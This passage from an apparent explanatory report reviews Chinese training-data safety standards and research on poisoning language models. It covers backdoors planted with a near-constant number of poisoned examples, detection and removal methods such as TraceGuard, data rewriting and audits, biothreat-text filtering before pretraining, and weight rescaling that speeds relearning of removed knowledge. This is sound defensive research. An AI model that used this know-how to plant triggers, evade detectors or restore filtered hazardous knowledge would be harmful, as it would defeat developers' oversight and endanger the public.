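A limit on the rate of bad content suits harms that grow roughly with their share of the data, such as abusive language or pornography, where the difference between 1% and 10% matters more than any single page. It works poorly against poisoning, because a few documents can do the damage and their share shrinks as the dataset grows. Sampling is somewhat more useful for catching poisoned instruction data. If 250 poisoned examples are hidden among 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include at least one about 92% of the time. GB/T 45652 specifies a sample of roughly this size from filtered fine-tuning data and allows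 no known risky content in it, so one recognised example fails the check.

GB/T 45652 also addresses poisoning directly, but its Chinese wording only recommends that developers test for poisoned data and repair or filter what they find, and the corresponding check is optional. The recommendation covers attacks meant to make the model worse in general and attacks meant to make it fail on inputs with particular features. The draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), listed poisoning as a risk, but its requirements included no specific measure against it.

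### Tracing bad data after training

The record-keeping rules in SAMR's companion standard may be more useful against poisoning than the pass marks. Developers must attach information about its origin to each training sample. This includes the address of a web page, or the names of a purchased dataset and its supplier. Developers must also separate and label batches of training data so that they can trace what the model trained on. An assessor checks the origin information on at least 1,000 samples from each type of source.

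If someone finds a poisoned page, the developer can use these records to look up everything else from the same site. The batch labels could help the developer work out when the model first trained on the page, and perhaps return to a copy of the model saved before then. The records don't identify the poison, and they are less useful if an attacker spreads it over hundreds of sites.

Developers must also record how they filtered each dataset, what the filter found and what they did about it. For training data that another AI service generated, they must note the provider, the version and the date. Such records would have helped in a case like OpenAI's, where training on one model's answers may have passed the goblin habit to the next.

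When people ask for their information to be removed, the companion standard requires the developer to delete it within a set time. The developer should also make it unrecoverable, for example by overwriting or physically destroying the storage. The rule covers only the stored record and doesn't mention retraining or unlearning.

### Testing the answers as well as the data

A developer who follows GB/T 45654 must test the model itself, which is the standard's best protection against a filter that appears to work but leaves the model unsafe. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The reference method uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions chosen to cover those risks, so a 10% failure rate on the test does not imply the same rate in ordinary conversations.

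A model that refused every question would produce no risky content and do very well on this test, so the standard also tests refusals. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second bank includes questions on China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, as well as on gender, age and health. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model decline to discuss politics. The model has to answer acceptably, which may be one reason the standard requires a "reasonable" mix of domestic data whenever a developer uses foreign data, though it gives no ratio.

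These tests can catch failures that the data checks miss, including over-cautious behaviour that filtering or safety training may have caused. But an average over many risks can hide a complete failure on one. If only the minimum 20 of 2,000 questions concern privacy, a model could fail all 20 and lose just one percentage point. The tests would also miss a backdoor unless a question happened to contain its trigger.

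Developers could also train to the test. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it doesn't require the final assessment to use different questions. Monthly updates to the assessment banks should help a little. According to Woo, specialised agencies already help companies pass a 2,000-question ideological test. That doesn't prove that the models are worse than their scores suggest, but a score is more convincing when the developer hasn't seen the questions.

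Woo also reports that researchers found Chinese chatbots safer than American ones by some measures, with less violence and pornography. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, said that recent tests also showed them to be easier to trick in English into giving dangerous information. When American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, much of the political censorship disappeared, and they concluded that much of it happens after training. The article doesn't say whether the models' developers had followed the new standard, so these findings don't test the 5% rule. They do suggest that a chatbot service's good behaviour in China may depend heavily on filters that aren't included when someone downloads the model.

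### Doubts about enforcement

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research group that translated the standard, is unsure how much of it the authorities can enforce. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) points to how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards, and that China often publishes the full texts months late. In December 2025, CSET still hadn't found a public copy of the final GB/T 45652, which had been in effect for seven weeks.

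The known penalties are mostly based on binding law rather than on the standard's numbers. In December 2025, regulators in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI platform and ordered it to fix its failings. The operator had not set up the required security and moderation systems, and its chatbot had produced prohibited material. The regulators acted under the Cybersecurity Law and the interim rules on generative AI, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Shanghai authorities suspended some services whose operators had skipped mandatory security assessments, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

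On 30 April 2026, the national internet regulator began a four-month enforcement campaign. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists missing filings, unsafe training-data practices and data poisoning among the targets of its first phase. By September, the authorities had removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). These totals cover published content and the services that carried it, and do not show how many developers had their training data sampled or how many fell short of 96%.

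## Poisoned instruction data and the effect of removing it

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly changes as the dataset grows. This undermines China's percentage limits, which would work against poisoning if larger datasets took more poisoned examples to affect. It also makes repairs harder to judge, because a developer can remove nearly all the poison and still leave enough for a backdoor.

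### A fixed number of poisoned examples

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Some of the smaller models got half or double the standard amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each combination was run three times.

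Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter models and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter models. The largest models should have been much harder to attack if success depended on the share of poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow requests. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and they leave open whether subtler behaviours need more poisoned data.

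They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

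The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 training examples, an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) The poisoned Llama models still refused nearly all harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test.

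### Why the leftovers matter

Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned examples in an instruction dataset of 100,000, and a filter catches 90% of them. The filter cuts the poison from 1% of the data to about 0.1%, but the 100 remaining examples are still more than it took to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A filter can stop an attack without catching every poisoned example. If it caught 150 of 250 poisoned pretraining documents, the remaining 100 would probably be too few for the attack to work, at least for the gibberish attack. But a developer rarely knows how many examples the attacker planted or how many are needed to produce the behaviour. An estimate of the number still in the data is therefore more useful than the percentage removed.

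Souly and colleagues tried several ways of removing what was left of a backdoor by training further on clean data. When they continued pretraining a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version of the attack had worked almost perfectly at the start. In one run, the model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester was less likely to find the weakened backdoor by accident.

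Fine-tuning on clean data worked better. About 100,000 clean examples brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate to below 30%. But those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer can only write them after discovering that behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training, and they cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived it, especially in larger models. Adding clean data is therefore a poor substitute for removing the poisoned data.

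### Finding the suspect examples

One way to find poisoned examples is to look for outliers in a model's internal representations. A model turns each example into a long list of numbers, and similar examples get similar lists. Poisoned examples that share a trigger or a target may form a tight group or sit apart from the rest of the data. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *TraceGuard* and point out that attackers can design poison whose representations look like those of clean data. The methods can also flag legitimate examples that are unusual.

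A developer who already knows the unwanted behaviour can use data attribution to estimate each training example's influence on it. The developer calculates how training on the example would change the model's weights, then compares that with the change that would strengthen the behaviour. If the two changes point in the same direction, the example is suspect.

Influence scores usually rate examples one at a time, but poisoned examples have their effect in combination. Li and colleagues compared influence estimates with the six measures they use to find poisoned examples. For one attack, the correlations were weak, between −0.05 and 0.26. Yet deleting the group of examples chosen with those measures almost eliminated the attack, so ranking examples by individual influence may be a poor way to choose which group to delete.

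In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for poisoning by examining the model instead of the training data. They target poisoning that affects a whole task, such as making a model mention Guatemala whenever somebody asks for a short poem. The task itself triggers the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase for detection tools to recover. The auditor needs access to both the fine-tuned model and its base model, but not to the training data.

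The audit has two stages. The first covers 141 kinds of task, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes a short continuation of every prompt, and the auditor compares the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to each next token. In the second stage, both models answer the prompts for the three tasks with the largest average difference, and the auditor searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

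Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. The audit named the right task for 45 of those 53, and for 56 of the full 108. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had picked up the phrase "make sure" from ordinary training on dialogue summaries. The audit needs the comparison with the base model, because without it the second stage raised false flags in 96 of 430 checks on clean models.

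These results depend heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers took the target task off the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The audit also did worse when the ordinary training data was more varied. The main models had trained on 20 ordinary tasks. When the researchers retrained 12 of them with 40 or 100, the audit named the right task for at most two, down from eight. Checking the top ten tasks instead of the top three brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took more than three times as much computation. Real instruction datasets often cover many tasks, so a developer would probably need to check the top ten.

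The same researchers tested whether access to the model's internals would help. Comparing internal states with those of the base model put the target task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 models, while comparing token probabilities did so for 73. They also tested whether answers containing the planted content looked unusual inside the model, but this identified them barely better than guessing. Although the test used the model's answers rather than its training examples, it is a reason to be cautious about relying on outliers alone.

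A developer who has the training data can use the audit's result to search it, but searching for the reported phrase may not be enough. One model had learned from ten poisoned examples to name Central American countries in its verses. The word that most often revealed this behavior was "shiny", which occurred in three of the ten and in none of the 1,000 ordinary examples. Deleting every example with "shiny" would leave seven poisoned ones, which might still have a noticeable effect, since the original ten led the model to name such a country in 52% of its verses. Inspecting every training example for the task would be safer.

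### What the removal controls rule out

Li and colleagues designed the TraceGuard filter for models that learn from pictures paired with text, so its success rates may not carry over to language models. Their experiments are still a good template for testing whether removal worked.

TraceGuard filters the data before training and doesn't require knowledge of the attack. It uses a public image-and-text model to calculate six measures for each example. Some compare the example's neighbours, for instance by testing whether similar pictures have similar captions. Others detect phrases that recur unusually often or that make the caption fit its picture less well. TraceGuard flags examples that stand out in several rankings and uses the data to determine how many to delete.

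Across 19 attack set-ups, the removal method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The researchers then trained new models on the remaining data. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

Deleting data can lower an attack's success rate even if the filter picked the wrong examples. For three of the attacks, Li and colleagues therefore compared TraceGuard with four alternatives, training three models for each. The table gives the average attack success rates.

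| Data removed before training | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| As many examples as TraceGuard flagged, chosen at random | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| As many examples, chosen by ordinary similarity measures | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| The examples TraceGuard flagged | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Every poisoned example | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

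Removing data at random left most of the attack in place, so the attack did not fail simply because the model trained on less data. Choosing what to remove by ordinary measures, such as how well a picture matches its caption, did little better than chance, which suggests that not just any sensible cleaning would have worked.

Removing every poisoned example shows what a perfect filter would achieve. For BadCLIP++, the measured attack success rate was 5.6% even with no poison in the data, so TraceGuard's 4.2% is not evidence that a backdoor survived, though it would look like it without this comparison. Only researchers who planted the poison can run this test exactly. A developer facing a real attack can still run the random comparison if they know how to trigger the behaviour.

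A developer who trains one repaired model and tests it once could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because attack success rates can vary widely between runs. With random removal, the success rate of the Text-Guided Backdoor had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across runs. TraceGuard left another attack, TokenSwap, with a success rate of 39.2% in the main comparison and 6.3% in a later controlled run.

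Li and colleagues ran further controls, once each, to explain some poor results. In the main comparison, TraceGuard detected 91% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still worked. In the control runs, the attack's success rate was 81.2% with no filtering and 91.7% after TraceGuard. The rate was 79.0% when the researchers deleted only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean data, and 1.6% when they also deleted the poisoned examples it had missed. The small share of poison that TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack, much as the results of Souly and colleagues would suggest.

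Against another attack, Shadowcast, TraceGuard cut the success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, but the model's score on its ordinary task fell from 90.2% to 72.0%. The score was similarly low, at 69.7%, when the researchers deleted only detected poison and kept every clean example, so wrongly deleted clean examples don't seem to explain the drop. The model had apparently been learning something useful from the poisoned examples too. In such a case a better detector wouldn't help, and the developer would have to replace or repair the lost examples.

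TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ attack at all four poison rates tested below 5%. The pretraining attacks of Souly and colleagues used far less poison, thousandths of a percent or less. On collections with no poison, TraceGuard deleted 5–10% of the data from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources. Attackers who know how it works can sometimes evade it. In one such test, it caught only 12.7% of the poison, and the attack then succeeded 16.5% of the time.

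### Rewriting with known-good examples

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) propose rewriting every example before fine-tuning. They argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a backdoor once a model has learned it, so the defence should come earlier. Rewriting everything also means the developer doesn't have to find the poisoned examples first.

For each training example, their software retrieves the three most similar texts from a collection of known-good ones. A language model then rewrites the example to remove any malicious intent, using the retrieved texts as a guide to what a safe version might look like.

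Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that the known-good texts help. They assume that the rewriter in effect treats its task as either benign or malicious, and that the extra texts affect its output only through that judgement. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of benign with the texts = odds of benign without them × P(texts | benign) ÷ P(texts | malicious)

Known-good texts are more likely in a benign context than in a malicious one, so the ratio on the right is above 1 and the odds improve. The proof doesn't show by how much. A rise from 10% to 11% would satisfy it, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

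These experiments covered five backdoors in four small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned, which is far more than a real attacker could expect to plant. Without a defence, the models complied with 74.6% of the test requests that contained a trigger. Rewriting with known-good texts reduced this to 30.7%, and rewriting with the safety instructions alone reduced it to 40.2%.

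Asking the rewriter to paraphrase each example, with no mention of safety, gave 41.0%. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from rewording alone, perhaps because it broke up the trigger phrases. The best defence applied during or after training left 49.0%.

The known-good texts mattered more against poison that has no trigger and weakens a model's refusals in general. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The models then complied with 57–76% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Paraphrasing the data did not help the two Llama models, but rewriting it with known-good texts lowered compliance to 26–35% in all four. This was a large improvement but not a cure, since Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 33.4% of the requests after training on the rewritten data, compared with 2.1% before the poisoning.

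Halloran and Bhatt did not compare rewriting with deletion, so their results don't show which is better. A fair test would start with one poisoned dataset and train a separate model after each of four changes: deleting the flagged examples, deleting the same number at random, rewriting the flagged examples, and rewriting the whole dataset. It should also include reworded triggers. The published tests used the triggers the researchers had planted, so a model that had learned to respond to the rewriter's version of a trigger would have passed.

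### What rewriting costs

Rewriting adds a modest amount of computing time. In one small test, it raised the total time for preparing the data, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Its effect on useful content is harder to judge. Halloran and Bhatt measured this by rewriting LIMA, an ordinary instruction dataset, fine-tuning the four models on the result and giving them seven standard tests. With known-good texts, the average scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

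Six of the seven tests measure knowledge, reasoning or common sense, and the seventh measures how well a model follows instructions. None would show whether a rewritten answer had lost a necessary warning or an important detail. Such losses are a real risk because the rewriter was told that an attacker had altered every text and that it should keep its replies terse. The software also cut off each rewrite at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. These settings might suit a short poisoned request but could ruin a long, correct explanation.

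Some scores rose more than expected if rewriting had only preserved the data. On a test of easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.2% after training on the original LIMA and 76.5% after training on a version rewritten without known-good texts. The model may have been learning from the rewriter's style as well as from the original examples. That helped here, but a rewriter's bad habits could spread just as easily, and OpenAI's goblins suggest the danger of passing a whole dataset through one model.

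### Choosing what to drop, rewrite or retrain

Deleting poisoned examples makes most sense when the developer knows what they have in common and can search for all of them. If the developer has only a general detector with unknown recall, enough poisoned examples could remain for the attack to work.

Dropping all of a contributor's data also removes examples that the detector missed. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although little research has examined how practical this would be.

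A developer needs better evidence than a few flags before dropping a contributor. A filter that wrongly flags 5.4% of clean data would flag about 54 of 1,000 examples from an honest contributor. Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof of bad intent. A sensible developer would compare the contributor's flag rate with everyone else's and have someone read the flagged examples. A few confirmed cases of poisoning would justify dropping the rest of the contributor's data, at least until someone has checked it.

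Rewriting everything is more attractive when the poison could be anywhere and the exact wording of the data doesn't matter much. Casual conversation may lose little when rewritten, but computer code and legal or medical answers are riskier to rewrite because a small change can make them wrong. The attack still succeeded about 31% of the time in the published tests, so rewriting is too weak to be the only defence. It could help with doubtful examples that remain after the developer deletes the confirmed poison, although Halloran and Bhatt did not test that combination.

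If a model has already trained on the poison, the developer also has to retrain from a clean checkpoint, a copy saved before the model saw the suspect examples. For instruction data, this is usually the pretrained model, which the developer probably still has, and repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean examples takes even less compute, but is reasonable only if the developer knows the planted behaviour and can measure whether it has gone.

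For most poisoned instruction datasets, the best-supported repair is to delete the confirmed poisoned examples and everything else from the same source, then fine-tune again from the pretrained model. This works only if the pretrained model is clean, which a developer who downloaded it from someone else can't assume.

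## Removing biological-threat text before pretraining

A developer who trains a model from scratch can delete unwanted text before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025; ICLR 2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues deleted text related to biological weapons, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The study is some of the best evidence that deletion before pretraining lasts longer than repairs made afterwards, though a paper from October 2026 disputes how much the study's main test proves.

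The researchers came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards added after training tend to leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues cite many experiments in which a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer brought it back.

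The study tested models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The study did not test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. The questions come with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which the researchers used as examples of what to remove and, later, to teach the removed knowledge back to the model.

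### The two-stage filter

The filter starts with a word list. To build it, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the papers and pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their biology papers were in threat-related ones. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses", "viral evolution" and the less useful "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stay in the training data without further checks.

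A classifier can then check the documents that the word list flags. The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, which look little like web text, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and label about 75,000 web documents. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so low that the filter would delete a document even if the classifier gave it only a 2% chance of being threat-related.

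Running both stages over all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The word list takes so little computation that the researchers didn't count it, and with it, the classifier only has to process 8% of the documents.

Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and instructions. The two main filter settings, "strong" and "weak", differed only in the final phase. In the web text, both deleted every document flagged by the word list. This removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million. In the final phase, the strong filter again deleted everything the word list flagged, or 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents, and deleted only 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered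 model's token count.

In a test, the word list caught 98% of the threat-related documents. Most of these were papers from the same collection or rewritten versions of them, so the list could miss more on unfamiliar kinds of web page. Its precision was 44%, but more than a third of the test documents were threat-related. The share on the web is far smaller, so precision there would probably be lower. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier was roughly right at that setting, about one in nine of the documents that the word list flagged was threat-related.

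Even with the classifier, the filtering made some odd deletions. In the final phase, the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false positive rates are probably high. Like OpenAI with DALL·E 2, they preferred deleting too much to missing something.

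### Scores before any retraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. Before testing the models, they had to deal with a weakness in WMDP-Bio. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, though random guessing should give 25%. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of the questions from the choices alone, so the researchers dropped those and kept 868. They also made a harder version of the test that measures how probable the model finds each answer on its own, without showing it the other choices, and takes the most probable one as its choice.

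| Training data | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, choices hidden | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the choices hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They still beat chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because the wording of the answers still contained some clues. To check whether the filtered models simply had less practice with multiple-choice tests, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice items. Both improved by about two percentage points on the threat questions, so the gap stayed the same.

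General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model did better than the unfiltered one, mostly because of a single reading comprehension test, but each row of the table describes one training run, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Using the classifier throughout gave nearly the same protection as deleting everything on the word list, so a developer with a better classifier might be able to delete much less. The researchers trained a model on data filtered at the 0.5 threshold but did not include it in their main tests.

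The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after training. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on dangerous subjects but unchanged on others. Before any retraining, the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the choices were hidden.

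All these models were weak by current standards. The unfiltered one answered 52.8% of the full WMDP-Bio set correctly, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text. A larger model might work out more of the missing biology from the text that remains, and this study can't show how much.

### Teaching the removed knowledge back

A model can score low on a test and still have the knowledge, so the main check was to train the models on the kind of text that had been removed and see how quickly they improved. A little training should bring back knowledge that a safeguard merely hides, but a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the new text.

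O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. They did this four times for each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

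The difference was just as clear when nobody was trying to restore the knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia articles, the circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the threat questions did not rise. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

It is less clear how well this protects against a determined attacker. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, while training one of the models from scratch took more than 15,000 processor-hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think finding good training material would be harder, and note that WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000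 to make. But the papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research, so much of that money presumably paid experts to choose papers and write questions, and an attacker may not need to do either as carefully.

The researchers also tried adding false biology papers to the filtered data, which differs from rewriting flagged text to make it harmless. Adding the false papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the threat questions.

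### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the kind of information that was removed from its training data if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the kind of paper the filter removed. The filtered and unfiltered models answered the questions once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one.

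A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore still fetch the missing facts, and a user who runs the model on their own hardware controls what it can search. Circuit breaking disrupted the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from, so filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was supplied. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on biology papers and then supplied the abstract, every combination of safeguards failed.

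The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows only that the models could find an answer in a passage. It doesn't show that they could explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't otherwise understand it, or combine several papers into a workable plan, which would be more worrying. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to do it.

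The same limitation could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could filter the model's training data, keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and connect that database only for users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers. If something went wrong, it could disconnect the database.

### The rescaling challenge

When the study came out, the University of Oxford quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this doesn't follow, because even a perfect filter cannot guarantee that a model will be slow to learn the material the filter removed.

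They prove the point with a deliberately tiny example. The input is either +1 or −1, and the task is to repeat it. The model multiplies the input by a single weight, *a*, so the right value is *a* = 1. A model that has never trained on the task starts with *a* = 0 and always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error, by a standard measure, is

½(*a* − 1)²

The slope of this curve at *a* = 0 is −1, so one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weight to *a* = 1 if the step size is 1. In that one step, the model goes from no knowledge of the task to perfect performance. Real models are far more complex, but a guarantee that holds for all models would have to hold for this one too.

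Something similar could happen in a language model if the text left after filtering teaches skills that make the removed subject easy to learn. A model trained on a lot of ordinary biology might need only a few papers to learn about a dangerous virus.

The second part of the argument concerns how the weights are written down. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how strongly each word affects the model's processing of another. For each pair of words, the model multiplies a "query" computed from one by a "key" computed from the other. Anyone with the weights can multiply all the query weights by a number α and divide all the key weights by it:

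(α × query) × (key ÷ α) = query × key

The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but it learns differently. With α = 8, a given change to a query weight has an eighth of its former effect on the output, and gradient descent makes changes that are an eighth as large. The query weights therefore learn as if their step size were 64 times smaller, and the key weights as if theirs were 64 times larger. This holds for plain gradient descent, and other training methods need a separate analysis. The rescaling requires no data and only one pass through the query and key weights.

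Rosati and colleagues tried it on two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned both models on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and kept another 100 for testing. Each run lasted 293 updates, and they did three runs for each row of the table.

| Model | α | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, test questions |
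|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 1 (unchanged) | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model, although it had lost no knowledge. According to O'Brien and colleagues' figures, the unfiltered model could already answer 53% of the full question set before this training, while the filtered model could answer only 40%.

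### What relearning speed can show

Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is missing. A developer could take a model that had learned all of it, rescale the weights so that the model relearns slowly, and present that as evidence that the filter worked.

Quick relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was there all along, either. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into categories, then used an unlearning method to remove its ability to recognise two of them. The model took about 252 updates to relearn those categories. A copy that had never trained on the sorting task needed only 75, because its general language training had prepared it well. An auditor who treated fast learning as a sign of hidden knowledge would therefore have suspected the copy that had never been trained on the task. When the researchers rescaled one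 of the unlearned models, its relearning time fell from 280 updates to 25.

Two models trained on the same text can also give different results in a relearning test if they saw that text in a different order. In experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, Rosati and colleagues introduced the same material at different points in a longer training run. The model generally relearned the material faster when it had first been trained on it late in the run.

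Rosati and colleagues sometimes claim more than this. In their introduction, they call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of how the weights were written down, and suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tampering once that is taken into account. Their experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. They also tried α = 8 only on the filtered model. By their own reasoning, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model, and the unfiltered model might have become faster still.

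They also trained differently from the original test, using fewer than 300 updates on the benchmark's own questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The question set included the 405 items that other models could answer from the choices alone, so the models may partly have learned to recognise answers that look right. The slowed unfiltered model finished with 43% on the test questions, well below the 53% it had scored on the full set before training. The comparison is rough, with only 100 test questions, but it suggests that the training may have damaged the model. A real attacker who noticed this would change the step size and try again.

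Rosati and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they describe the result as a limit on what missing information can guarantee by itself and accept that filtering may still slow an attack. Their paper is very recent, and there seems to be no published reply yet.

Several of the original findings don't depend on relearning speed. Rescaling leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so the filtered models still perform worse on the subject when a user downloads them, and their general-ability scores still stand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering, and an ordinary company adapting a model has no reason to rescale its weights first. Rescaling does cast doubt on the claim that a deliberate attacker would need hundreds of millions of tokens to restore the removed knowledge.

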